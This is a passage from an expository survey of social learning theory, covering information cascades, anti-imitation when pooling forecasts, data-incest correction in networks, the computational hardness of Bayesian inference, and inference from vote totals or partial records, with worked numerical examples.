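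For normal signals it is enormous. Let the signal have mean +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ in both. After t guesses, the log-odds of the true state are approximately

(2√2/σ) × √(log t),

and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as t grows. With visible signals the log-odds would be about 2t/σ². For σ = 1 and a million people, the formula gives log-odds of 10.5, about as much as five visible signals would provide. A million A's in the worked model give 14.5, or between fourteen and fifteen typical signals, because extreme signals are less scarce there.

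Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also studied how long it takes until nobody makes another mistake. The expected time is infinite for normal signals but finite for some distributions where strong signals are more common, which disproved Sørensen's conjecture that it is always infinite. Under any signal distribution, a large number of switches between the two guesses is exponentially unlikely, so when learning takes very long, it is because a few runs of wrong guesses have lasted very long.

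Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, consider whether a planner could speed up learning. The planner sees all the guesses, decides what to tell each person about them, and can pay people to make one guess or the other. Hiding some guesses can help. In one of their examples, nearly everyone has a signal that is right two times in three, and very rarely someone gets conclusive proof. If everyone sees all the earlier guesses, people follow the first one until someone gets proof that it is wrong, and a wrong herd forms about one time in three. If the planner hides the first guess from the second person, the third person can use two independent guesses, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to 7/27, about 26 percent.

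But for signals whose F(x) shrinks like x^α with α of 1 or more, they prove that no such policy makes learning efficient unless the expected payments are infinite. Paying people to go against the herd makes them rely more on their own signals, but anyone who follows the herd despite the payment gives everyone later a stronger reason to follow it, so the next payment has to be larger.

Learning is so slow because people choose the threshold that is best for their own guess, and after a long run of A's, others learn almost nothing from a guess made with that threshold. The slowness doesn't come from reducing each signal to an A or a B. In the worked model, a planner who could dictate the thresholds could make the chance of a mistake fall exponentially, as it does with visible signals.

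### More than two states, and people who choose repeatedly

Unbounded signals are both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed learning when there are two states, but they are too demanding a requirement when there are three or more. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of normal signals centred on the true state, which is 1, 2 or 3. A very high signal is near-proof of state 3 and a very low one is near-proof of state 1, but no signal is comparably strong evidence for state 2. With the paper's standard deviation of 1.2, the best signal for state 2 favours it over each neighbour by a factor of only about 1.4. A higher signal would strengthen the case against state 1 but weaken the case against state 3, and a lower signal would do the reverse.

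People can learn that the state is 2 even when no signal can at first persuade anyone to take action 2. This happens in simulations with three actions, each correct in one state, where the starting beliefs give state 2 a probability of only 0.1. If the state is 2, the first person wrongly takes action 1 or 3. But a sufficiently high signal will convince someone that action 1 is worse than action 2, and a sufficiently low one will convince someone that action 3 is worse than action 2. People therefore switch between 1 and 3, and the switching gradually becomes evidence for state 2. Eventually someone takes action 2, and later people settle on it.

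Kartik and colleagues call the general condition *excludability*. Whenever one action is better than another in some states, a single signal must be able to convince a person that it is better, whatever that person believed beforehand. No one has to be able to find the right action alone, as long as someone can always rule out a wrong one. With only two states, ruling out the wrong action is the same as finding the right one. Whether excludability holds depends on people's preferences as well as their signals.

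A similar slowdown occurs in groups whose members choose repeatedly, each time receiving a new signal and seeing their neighbours' latest choices. A person working alone would learn exponentially fast, and n people who shared their signals would learn n times as fast. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show that people who see only each other's choices gain far less from being in a group. If each signal is right 90 percent of the time, no group, however large, learns more than ten times as fast as one person alone. A group of a thousand thus loses at least 99 percent of its information. If choices became much better evidence than private signals, people would stop using their signals, and the choices would stop improving as evidence.

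That argument assumes rational, self-interested people. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, drops the assumption and shows that there is a fixed limit on how fast the slowest learner can learn, however large the group. The limit holds under any rules of behaviour, including rules that a planner dictates. To make few mistakes, people must stay with the choice their neighbours are making even when their own signals disagree. If everyone is that reluctant to switch, the whole group can remain stuck on the wrong choice. Dictated rules can restore efficient learning when people choose once each in a line, but they cannot remove this limit when people choose repeatedly.

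## How are signals recovered when each choice shows the chooser's exact belief?

A guess of A or B shows only which side of a threshold a signal lay on, but an announced probability can show the person's exact belief. Suppose each person receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between their forecast and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the state is A and 0 if it is B. Someone who thinks A has probability p and forecasts x has an expected penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is smallest when x = p. Each person therefore does best by announcing their true belief, and everyone who sees the forecast learns that belief exactly.

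Beliefs are easiest to combine as logarithms of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding their logarithms. In base 2, adding one unit doubles the odds. In the two-urn model, a ball marked a therefore counts as +1 and a ball marked b as −1. Even odds are 0, and a forecast of 4/5 is +2.

### One forecast at a time

When people forecast in a line and see every earlier forecast, each person takes over the previous person's log-odds and adds their own signal. If fₜ is the log-odds of the t-th forecast and sₜ is the t-th signal, then

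fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + sₜ, and so sₜ = fₜ − fₜ₋₁.

The balls a, a, b, b are one of the four signal histories that could produce the guesses AAAA. The forecasts would be 2/3, 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, which are base-2 log-odds of 1, 2, 1 and 0. Starting from the prior log-odds of 0, the successive changes are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which identify each ball as an a (+1) or a b (−1). Someone who saw only the guesses would put the probability of A at 4/5, but someone who saw the forecasts could tell that the evidence is evenly balanced. Adding the log-odds of the four forecasts as if they were independent would give 4, or odds of 16 to 1 for A.

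The latest forecast is enough to judge the state. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, point out that a rational person in this setting imitates only their immediate predecessor. Earlier forecasts are useful only for working out the individual signals.

No cascade can start, because even after a long run of confident forecasts, a person who draws a b signal lowers the log-odds by one, and everyone can see the change. Lee (1993) proved that a sufficiently fine set of choices leads people to the truth. In the teaching slides *Lecture 14*, Pei (2021) states the theorem for forecasts between 0 and 1, which converge to the true state with probability one. This result doesn't require unbounded signals, unlike the corresponding result for two-option guesses.

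### Several forecasts at once

Now suppose two people forecast in each round, each seeing all earlier forecasts but not the other's current one. The first pair have signals of +2 and −1, and the second pair +1 and 0.

| | First person | Second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 signals | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| Round 1 forecasts (log-odds) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Round 2 signals | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2 forecasts (log-odds) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

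Both people in round 2 start from the first round's total of 1 and add their own signal. Their forecasts sum to 3, but that sum counts the first round's total twice. A reader in round 3 should subtract one copy, which gives 3 − 1 = 2, the true total of the four signals, or odds of 4 to 1. Adding all four forecasts gives 4, or odds of 16 to 1, because it counts the first round's total three times.

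The same bookkeeping works for any number of people per round. Let n people forecast in each round, let Fₜ be the sum of their forecasts in round t, Sₜ the sum of their signals, and Pₜ the public log-odds before the round begins. Each forecast is Pₜ plus one signal, so Fₜ = nPₜ + Sₜ. The next public belief should contain Pₜ only once:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + Sₜ = Fₜ − (n − 1)Pₜ.

Replacing Pₜ by the same expression one round earlier, and repeating, gives

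Pₜ₊₁ = Fₜ − (n − 1)Fₜ₋₁ + (n − 1)²Fₜ₋₂ − (n − 1)³Fₜ₋₃ + …

With four people per round, the weights on past rounds, starting from the latest, are 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81. With two people per round, the weights alternate between 1 and −1. With one person per round, every weight except the latest is zero, which is the rule for the line.

Suppose the signals in three rounds of four people sum to 2, 1 and −1. The forecasts then sum to 2, 9 and 11. The rule gives 11 − 3 × 9 + 9 × 2 = 2, which is the correct total. Adding the forecasts gives 22, which implies odds of about four million to one. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment based on the four-person version.

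A negative weight is called *anti-imitation*. If the second-round forecasts are held fixed, a higher first-round forecast means that the second-round people must have seen worse signals, since they started from a higher point and ended at the same forecast. The negative weight doesn't reflect distrust of the early forecasters, and each first-round signal still counts exactly once in the final total. Eyster and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who read one another's reports every day. A merely good report today is bad news if yesterday's reports were all great.

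Agreement on a claim can therefore be evidence against it. Eyster and Rabin (2011), in *Rational Observational Learning*, consider two rounds of three people, in which all six say that A has a probability of 60 percent. After the first round, the public odds of A are 1.5³, or 27 to 8, so a second-round person with no private information would have said 77 percent. All three said 60 percent instead, so each must have had a signal that alone would put A at about 31 percent. Pooling all six signals gives odds of 8 to 27, a probability of about 23 percent (the paper prints 25). The same unanimity would imply a probability of exactly 50 percent with two people per round, and below 4 percent with four.

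The growing weights also make the rule sensitive to small errors. With four people per round, a sixth-round reader who miscopies the first-round sum by 0.1 and applies the rule mechanically will be off by 8.1, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 250. When everyone reasons exactly, the forecasts themselves never swing this much, because the large positive and negative terms cancel.

### When must a reader subtract?

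In a 2013 draft of *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (published in a journal in 2014), Eyster and Rabin work out which patterns of observation require anti-imitation. They assume two equally likely states, independent signals, forecasts that reveal beliefs exactly, and common knowledge of rationality and of who observes whom. They focus on cases of *impartial inference*, where a person's forecast is as good as if they had seen every signal that reached them, directly or through other people.

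Under these assumptions, somebody anti-imitates if and only if the network contains a *shield*. A shield has a source, two intermediaries who both learn from the source but not from each other, and a reader who observes all three. Eyster and Rabin call the pattern a *diamond* if the reader observes both intermediaries, whether or not the reader also observes the source. They prove that inference is impartial whenever every diamond is a shield.

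Every signal should count once. The source's signal is in its own forecast and in every forecast that draws on it, so the weights on those forecasts must add up to 1. In the simplest shield, the two intermediaries each get a weight of 1 because nobody else passes on their signals, so the source must get −1. The same sum holds in the four-person rule, where it is 9 − 4 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 1 for a first-round person seen from round 4.

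Anyone who never subtracts can therefore imitate very little. Eyster and Rabin prove that, without anti-imitation, nobody can rationally imitate two people who have observed a common predecessor. In the abstract of the journal version, also titled *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, they state the limit as imitating "on net, at most one person" within any set of interconnected people. Two people can both deserve full weight only if they share no source, which is rare after the first few forecasts.

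The starting odds are also a shared source. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 percent, and two forecasters with independent information both say 50 percent. Each has seen evidence that moved the odds from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 9. Combining their evidence raises the odds to 9 to 1, so a reader should put the probability at 90 percent. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 50 percent, because the low base rate pulls down both forecasts.

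Delays also create shields. If forecasts come one at a time but each person sees all earlier ones except the most recent, the third and fourth people both use the first person's forecast without seeing each other's. The sixth person should add the third and fourth forecasts and subtract the first. Later people ignore about a third of their predecessors, imitate a third and anti-imitate a third. In Eyster and Rabin's example, the first person puts the probability of A at 5/6, and the third and fourth both put it at 2/3. A sixth person with no signal should have odds on A of 2 × 2 / 5, or 4 to 5, and so lean slightly towards B although all three forecasts favour A.

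Their most familiar example is a tourist who sees locals queueing at a café and later learns that the local newspaper, which the locals read, gave it a top review. In the urn model, the newspaper and two locals each draw one ball, and both locals announce even odds. Either the newspaper drew an a and both locals drew b's, or the reverse. Before learning of the review, the tourist considers the two cases equally likely and gives the café a probability of 1/2 of being good. Once the tourist learns that the review was favourable, only the first case remains, and the probability falls to 1/3.

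In some networks, a reader can end up contradicting everyone they observe. In Eyster and Rabin's 2011 paper, five people make forecasts in each round, seeing only the round before. Four of them, all called Betty, each draw a ball, and the fifth, Gus, doesn't. Suppose Gus announces +2 and all four Bettys announce +1. Gus's forecast shows what everyone knew before the round, so each Betty must have drawn a b, and the total has dropped from +2 to −2. Everyone in the next round sees five forecasts in favour of A but forecasts B as more likely, even those who have just drawn an a. As the signals become weaker, the chance that this happens at least once approaches certainty.

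Anti-imitation can occur without exact forecasts, although the neat theorems require them. The 2013 paper opens with doctors who see which drugs earlier doctors prescribed but not what happened to the patients. A good drug cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. In one case, a doctor settles on a drug in the first period, and eleven doctors try it in the second. Two of them drop it after six failures each, and the other nine have too few patients to reach that point. The evidence is one cure and twelve failures, a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, so a third-period doctor should try something else. In another case, nobody uses the drug in the first period, and four doctors try it in the second. Three drop it after one failure each, and one keeps it after a cure. The ratio is now about 1.4, so the third-period doctor should use the drug, even though it was far more popular in the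 first case, where most of its popularity came from imitation.

### Tracing shared sources through a network

Engineers met this problem in sensor networks, where they call it *data incest*. Information comes back by several routes, and the receiver treats each arrival as new. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, describe a diner who rates a restaurant highly online. A second person reads the rating, eats there and also rates it highly. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and rates the restaurant highly again. If the first diner's evidence was worth +1 and the second diner's own meal was worth 0, the first diner's belief has risen to +2 even though the second rating added no new evidence.

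Their correction begins with a map of who influenced whom. Each rating is a separate point on the map, so one person's ratings at two different times are two points, and influence runs only forwards in time. For each pair of ratings, the map shows whether information from the earlier one could have reached the later one by any route. Let T be the table of these connections among the earlier ratings, with a 1 in row i and column m if rating i reaches rating m, and a 1 wherever a rating meets itself. Let t be a column with a 1 for each earlier rating that reaches the new reader. The correct weights w on the earlier log-beliefs solve

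T w = t, or w = T⁻¹ t.

Each row of this equation sets one source's total weight to 1, so that the source counts once. A solution always exists because the reader can find the weights one at a time, from the latest rating to the oldest. The latest rating has influenced no other, so its weight follows directly from its row. The reader then gives each older rating the weight that brings its source's total to 1.

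*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example with five points, in which the fifth gives the beliefs of the first four weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1. These are the same weights as in the two-person example, where the third-round reader adds the second-round beliefs and subtracts the first-round ones. If the link between the second and fifth points is removed, the fifth can no longer see the second's belief, which it still needs to subtract, so exact removal fails. The paper proves that exact removal works if and only if every belief with a non-zero weight is directly visible to the person who needs it.

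A website could do the subtraction and show each visitor one corrected rating. The weights depend only on the network, so Krishnamurthy and Hoiles suggest that one administrator could compute them without seeing any ratings and another could apply them without seeing the network. They also consider polls that ask people who they expect to win, where the answers include friends' opinions. A pollster may be able to make the subtraction possible in these polls by recruiting a few more respondents.

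The method works only if somebody knows the whole network of influence, which Hamdi and Krishnamurthy assume but which is seldom true outside a single website. The ratings in these models are also coarse, like the guesses in the urn game. The administrator prevents double-counting by converting each rating into a likelihood ratio and making sure it counts only once, but this can't restore information lost in the rating, so people can still herd.

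Loops of this kind were common in an experiment reported by Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, in which pairs of students took turns judging which of two sets of circles was larger on average, each seeing the other's last answer. In 79 percent of 1,658 trials, one student's answer could have come back to them through their partner. In 21 percent of all trials, such a loop occurred and at least one student also changed their answer. The experiment did not record the students' private impressions, so the data can't show whether anyone double-counted.

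### How hard can the calculation become?

A reader who can't see a shared source can't subtract it, but Bayes' rule still gives a correct answer. The reader has to list the signals that could have produced what they saw and weigh each possibility, as the tourist did before reading the review. This calculation splits into one small part per person in a line, because everyone sees the same history, but it generally doesn't split in a network where people see different parts of the history.

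*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies people who repeatedly announce their beliefs to their neighbours. It describes a general method called the *iterated elimination of infeasible signals*. A person starts with every possible list of signals and rules out those that conflict with what the neighbours announced. The person must work out what each neighbour would have announced under a given list, which depends on which lists that neighbour would have ruled out by then, and so on through the network. For twenty people with two possible signals each, the bound on the running time includes a factor of 2³⁹, about 550 billion.

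The first announcement reveals a person's own signal, and for the second, people add up their neighbours' signals. Hązła and colleagues prove that from the third announcement on, working out what to announce is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which almost all computer scientists think no fast solution exists.

The proof for exact beliefs encodes a known problem, exact cover, in a network. The problem is to decide whether some sets in a given collection can be picked so that every element lies in exactly one picked set. The network has one person for each set, with a private signal that is either positive or negative. It also has an intermediary for each element, who observes the people for the three sets containing that element and one extra person whom all the intermediaries observe. The signal strengths are chosen so that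 the intermediaries' announcements fit two explanations. Either every set's person had a positive signal and the extra person a negative one, or the extra person had a positive signal and the sets whose people had positive signals form an exact cover.

A reader who sees the intermediaries' announcements must therefore determine whether an exact cover exists. If one does, the second explanation is overwhelmingly more likely and the reader should be almost certain of one state; otherwise, the reader should be almost certain of the other. Approximating the correct belief is also hard, because even a rough answer would have to distinguish near-certainty of one state from near-certainty of the other.

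Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, strengthened the result for people who announce only A or B. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and it probably contains much harder problems than NP does. Their proof needs more rounds of announcements as the hidden puzzle grows more complicated. For exact beliefs, they proved that the calculation is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle (*#P-hard*). They conjectured that PSPACE-hardness also holds if people round their beliefs to a fixed number of digits.

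These theorems are about the worst case. The 2017 proof uses specially built networks and signals that would arise with exponentially small probability, and it leaves open whether typical cases are hard. A network of ideal reasoners may still reach the truth, even though no computer could quickly work out what each of them would say along the way.

The calculation is easy in many networks. Hązła and colleagues give a fast algorithm for any network in which people directly observe everyone who influences them, even indirectly, provided the number of possible choices is finite. The standard line and the arrangement with four people per round are both such networks. When choices show exact beliefs, the reader only has to solve a set of linear equations in a tree, where each person's information reaches the reader by only one route, and in other networks where beliefs always reveal the sum of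 the signals behind them. The 2018 paper also cites an earlier result that the calculation is fast in any network if the signals are normally distributed and people reveal their beliefs.

The hardness results are therefore a good reason to doubt models that assume perfect Bayesian reasoning in arbitrary networks, but they do little to justify double-counting when the correct calculation is easy. In a line, a reader only needs to read the last forecast. In rounds of four, a third-round reader needs one multiplication and one subtraction.

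## What can be inferred when only totals or part of the record are visible?

The corrections so far require the observer to know what each person had seen before choosing, whether people chose in a line or in a network with known links. Sales figures, download counts and vote tallies don't show this, because they give a total without the order of choices and sometimes leave people out. The observer then has to consider every complete history that could have produced the visible record.

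Let D be what the observer sees and h a complete list of choices in order. The probability of D in state θ is

P(D | θ) = Σ_h P(D | h) × P(h | θ).

P(h | θ) is the product of the single-choice probabilities used earlier. P(D | h) is the chance that history h would produce the record D. If D is only a total, P(D | h) is 1 if the choices in h add up to that total and 0 if they don't. The odds of A after seeing D are the starting odds times P(D | A) / P(D | B).

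In the model where signals vary in strength, suppose an observer learns only that two of three people said A. The three people heard the guesses in order.

| Order | Probability in state A | Probability in state B | Odds of A for this order | Chance of this order, given the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| A, B, A | 0.024 | 0.010 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| B, A, A | 0.100 | 0.023 | 4.3 | 0.56 |
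| Any of these | 0.143 | 0.076 | 1.9 | 1 |

If an observer knows only that two of three people said A and one said B, the B probably came first, because someone who has already heard an A needs a fairly strong signal to say B. But the observer can't be sure of the order, so the odds of A are 1.9 to 1, while naive counting gives 3 to 1. If the three people had also seen only totals, the third would have used a different threshold after one A and one B, and the odds would be 5 to 3.

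Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021), in *Sequential Naive Learning*, consider inference from totals even harder than inference from an ordered record. Ten A's and ten B's, for example, can come in 184,756 orders. But if the choosers also saw only totals, the observer can calculate the probability of each total from the probabilities of the totals one step earlier, which takes 231 entries per state for twenty people. Arieli and colleagues also name a more basic obstacle, which is that the observer has to know how accurate everyone's signals are. Observers rarely know this outside a laboratory.

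Averages lose information even when each person reports an exact belief. Suppose three people in the urn game announce their probabilities in turn, and a reader sees only that their log-odds average zero. The balls drawn could have been a, b, b or b, a, a. The last person's odds were 2 to 1, but the reader can't tell in which direction and is left at even odds. In a 2015 model by Larson, where people see only a summary of earlier choices, even a small share of old choices in the summary can cause lasting errors.

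### Up-votes and down-votes

Sometimes the totals are enough to recover the order in which people made their choices. *Information cascades* (Johnicholas, 2009) gives an example on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning. Sixty percent of posts are high quality and the rest are low quality. Each reader privately judges a post correctly 80 percent of the time, sees the numbers of up-votes and down-votes so far, and votes for whichever quality is more probable.

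The starting odds of high quality are 3 to 2. A private judgement of "high" multiplies them by 4, and "low" divides them by 4. The first reader therefore votes up after judging "high" (6 to 1) and down after judging "low" (3 to 8), so the vote reveals the judgement. After an up-vote, a second reader who privately judges the post "low" is back at 3 to 2 and still votes up.

Two up-votes can therefore mean either that the second reader agreed with the first, which has a probability of 5/7, or that the second reader up-voted against their own judgement. As in Banerjee's restaurant example, the second choice carries no information, so every later reader is in the second reader's position.

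If the first vote is down, the next reader still follows their own judgement. The full pattern is:

| Votes so far | Odds of high quality | What the next reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 to 2 | Votes their own judgement |
| Down-votes ahead by one | 3 to 8 | Votes their own judgement |
| Up-votes ahead by one or more | 6 to 1 | Votes up regardless |
| Down-votes ahead by two or more | 3 to 32 | Votes down regardless |

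Once up-votes outnumber down-votes, nobody votes down. A post with three up-votes and one down-vote must therefore have received them in the order down, up, up, up. The first two judgements cancel, the third favours high quality, and the fourth vote adds no information. The odds of high quality are 6 to 1, the same as after a single up-vote. Counting every vote as a separate judgement would give 24 to 1.

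The calculation is easy to get wrong. In the example in the first version of Johnicholas's post, a third reader who saw one vote each way and judged the item low quality had odds of 6 to 1 and voted up. Olle, who read the post, pointed out that the odds should be 3 to 8, and Johnicholas rewrote the example.

Another reader, Erik, objected that an ideal Bayesian would need prior probabilities for the possible orders of the votes, since the site doesn't show the order. That is right in general, and the model includes those probabilities as P(h | θ). They don't matter in this example, because every possible total has only one possible order. The votes alternate down, up, down, up until one side gets far enough ahead, and then they all go the same way. The site actually showed only up-votes minus down-votes, which would have been enough to find the odds.

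Eyster and Rabin similarly argue that a rational diner choosing between two restaurants should be no more convinced that restaurant A is better after learning that 98 of 100 people chose it than after learning that 4 of 6 did.

About 24 percent of low-quality posts end up with an endless run of up-votes. Johnicholas suggests that readers vote their personal judgement instead, and perhaps avoid looking at the score. Three up-votes and one down-vote would then really be worth 24 to 1, so what a tally means depends on what the voters were trying to do. Erik proposes separate counts for judgements made before and after looking at the consensus.

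### When the minority is the better guide

Hiding the order of choices does no harm in the voting example, but it can matter a great deal when some people know much more than others. *The wisdom of the minority* (Callander and Hörner, 2009) shows that it can then be best to ignore one's own information and follow the less popular option. This result requires that observers see only how many people chose each option, that choosers differ enough in how well informed they are, and that not too many of them are well informed.

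In a small example, both states are equally likely. Each person has a 1/5 chance of knowing the state for certain and otherwise has no clue. Those who know choose correctly. The others follow whichever option is ahead, and toss a coin if neither is. A fourth person with no clue then learns that two people chose A and one chose B.

| Order | Probability in state A | Probability in state B |
|---|---|---|
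| A, A, B | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 |
| A, B, A | 0 | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.032 |
| B, A, A | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0 |
| Any of these | 0.048 | 0.096 |

The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of B, the minority choice. Only someone who knows the state would go against a lead. If the B came second or third, the person who chose it must have known that the state was B. If the B came first, that person chose by coin toss and got it wrong, and the person who chose A next must have known that the state was A. B is more likely overall because an informed person has more chances to go against a mistaken run of A's than to start a correct run after a mistaken B.

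If each person knows the state with probability q, the odds of B are 3(1 − q)/(1 + q), so the minority is the better guide when q is below 1/2. When q is above 1/2, a wrong majority is too unlikely for this to hold. In Callander and Hörner's model, however, a lone dissenter can be the better guide even when most people are well informed.

If people can see the order of choices, they don't need this reasoning. The first person to break a run must know the state, so everyone afterwards should copy the latest choice.

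In *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) tested both predictions in the laboratory. Each subject had a small chance of being told which of two options was correct. When subjects saw the whole sequence, they followed their immediate predecessor, as the theory predicts. When they saw only totals, they tended to follow the majority, although the theory predicts that they would follow the minority.

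This doesn't necessarily mean they misread the totals, because the case for the minority depends on uninformed people almost never going against a lead. In the example above, if they make this mistake about 11 percent of the time, the two options are equally likely, and if they make it more often, the majority is the better guide. Brunner and Goeree found that models with mistakes fitted their data better, especially models in which subjects know that others make mistakes. The best-fitting model also lets people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take.

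Arieli and colleagues found a rule of thumb that doesn't require people to infer earlier signals. People take the share of earlier choices that were A as their starting probability of A, and update it with their own signal. They then choose A with a probability equal to the result, instead of always choosing the more likely option. In the urn game, if half of the earlier choices were A and the urn is A, the next person says A with probability 5/9. On average, a signal moves people towards the truth, so the share of correct choices tends to rise until nearly everyone is right. This works for any informative signals, even bounded ones. But each person is less likely to be right than if they chose the option they believe is more likely, so self-interested people have a reason to abandon the rule.

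### When refusals leave no trace

A doctor may know how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered it and decided against it. *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, studies this situation with a 2011 model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck. A group of n people decide in random order whether to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time and sees how many people have invested so far. Nobody sees refusals or knows their own place in the order.

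Someone who sees no investments may be first in line, or may be behind several people who all refused. They have to average over the possible positions. As long as nobody has invested, everyone follows their own signal, so the likelihood ratio of seeing none is

P(none | good) / P(none | bad) = (1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … + 0.3ⁿ⁻¹) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹).

This ratio is 0.63 for a group of three and 0.44 for a group of ten, and it always stays above 3/7 (about 0.43), the ratio for a single bad signal. A person with a good signal should therefore still invest, however large the group. A cascade of refusals can't occur in equilibrium, because if people who saw no investments refused regardless of their signals, nobody would ever invest, and seeing no investments would not be evidence against the project.

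Cascades of investment do occur. In a group of ten, a person with a bad signal should invest after seeing four investments, even though four is less than half the group. Unlike in the urn game, each further investment during the cascade still raises the odds that the project is good. For someone with a bad signal, those odds are 1.5 to 1 after four investments and 12.7 to 1 after nine. The later investors' signals remain hidden, but a higher count means fewer people could have refused unseen. Somebody who sees nine investments must be last, so nobody before them refused and the first four people all had good signals.

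Cavatorta and colleagues tested this with 195 subjects. They asked each subject to decide for every possible count and signal, so that waiting time couldn't reveal anyone's position. Anyone who has a good signal and sees no investments should invest. Subjects did so 71 percent of the time in groups of three, 46 percent in groups of ten and 41 percent in groups of nineteen. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that subjects read too much bad news into the lack of investments, and still find this after allowing for how other subjects actually behaved.

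However, the results in the larger groups are weak evidence of a serious misreading, because mistakes there cost almost nothing. In a group of ten, the right choice in this situation wins only 50.7 percent of the time if everyone else plays as predicted. With a £7 prize, a wrong choice therefore costs about ten pence on average. Subjects did better in groups of three, where mistakes cost more.

### Arriving after the start

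An observer may also learn the choices in order but suspect that other people chose before the record began. What the observer can infer then depends on whether the people in the record saw those earlier choices.

If the people in the record didn't observe the missing people's choices, those choices had no influence on the record and provide no evidence about the state, so the observer can start the calculation as usual. If they did observe them, the first visible choice may already belong to a cascade. In the urn game with the standard tie rule, the first person's guess of A gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A. If two people guessed earlier, and the guesser heard them but the observer didn't, the odds are 20 to 7. After a long line of guesses that only the guesser heard, the odds are close to 4 to 1, because the guess reflects those earlier guesses.

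Seeing more guesses then makes little difference. Three or more A's in a row give odds of exactly 4 to 1, however many people guessed before the observer arrived. The missing record matters much more for inferring the signals. If an observer hears AAAA, the first of those four people certainly drew an a if they were first in line, but there is only about a 0.6 chance that they did if many people guessed earlier.

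Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, think the standard model gives the first person too much influence, so they add earlier people whose choices nobody in the visible line saw. Each person in the line has a probability distribution for how many of the unseen people had favourable signals, adds what they can infer from the visible choices, and picks the option that more than half of all the signals probably favour.

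In simulations with 100 visible people and 1, 20 or 40 unseen ones, outcomes were similar to the original model's, as one would expect if unseen people add no evidence. When Srivathsan and colleagues instead had people choose at random, with probabilities that matched their beliefs, cascades still appeared if signals were right 80 or 90 percent of the time. With less accurate signals, a lasting tilt towards one option often replaced cascades.

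*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models people who have been choosing for so long that nobody knows when the sequence began. Each person sees only how many of the last few people adopted a risky option, so someone who sees that all of them did can't tell how long the run has lasted. Antić and Pei show that copying can then make a run better evidence, which reverses the lesson of the urn game.

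Suppose one person in five knows whether the option is good. Half of people have low costs and adopt it either way, while the cautious half want to adopt only if it is good. Each person sees the last three choices. If cautious people who don't know whether the option is good never join a run of adoptions, people adopt with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. A run of three adoptions then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2³, or about 1.7.

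Now suppose those people always join a run of three. If the option is good, nobody has a reason to break a run, so everyone eventually sees one. If it is bad, each choice has a one in ten chance of coming from a cautious person who knows this and breaks the run, and people see a run of three only 5/12 of the time. The likelihood ratio rises to 12/5, or 2.4. The copiers add no knowledge, but an unbroken run becomes better evidence because they keep it going until somebody with knowledge breaks it.

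Seeing only totals or part of the record can leave an observer unable to interpret a run of identical choices, even when everyone is rational. If cautious people need a likelihood ratio of at least 2 before they adopt, each should adopt when other cautious people do and stay out when they don't. Both patterns are equilibria, and the same three adoptions support different inferences in each. The effect depends on seeing at least two earlier choices, and it can reverse if people first have to learn from others that the option exists.

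### When nobody sees the choices

In other cases, people see others' outcomes but not their choices. A parent may know which children in the neighbourhood got sick, but not which were vaccinated. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study a line of people who each have a private signal, make a private choice and produce an outcome that everyone later in the line sees.

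Suppose a disease is either highly infectious or mild, and parents want to vaccinate only if it is highly infectious. The chances that a child gets sick are:

| | Highly infectious | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 10% | 5% |
| Not vaccinated | 50% | 25% |

If people knew whether a child had been vaccinated, each case of sickness would double the odds that the disease is highly infectious. But suppose they see only whether the child got sick, the public odds are even, and each parent's private signal is right three times in four. Parents then vaccinate with probability 3/4 if the disease is highly infectious and 1/4 if it is mild. The chance of sickness is 3/4 × 10% + 1/4 × 50% = 20% if the disease is highly infectious, and 1/4 × 5% + 3/4 × 25% = 20% if it is mild. The next parent therefore learns nothing from whether the child got sick, and faces the same problem with the same even odds.

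Danenberg and Wolitzky call this *oppositional confounding*. The state and the choice push the result in opposite directions, and the choice has the larger effect. In the other kind, *match confounding*, success shows only that the choice suited the state. A farmer who sees a neighbour's good harvest may conclude that the neighbour chose the right planting technique, without knowing which one it was.

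They prove that learning can fail from a range of starting beliefs in both cases if private signals are precise enough. If the signals are noisy enough, learning succeeds from all but exceptional starting beliefs. When parents have little private information, they all act on the public evidence, so others can predict whether they vaccinated and can interpret the result. Accurate private signals make parents' choices harder to predict.

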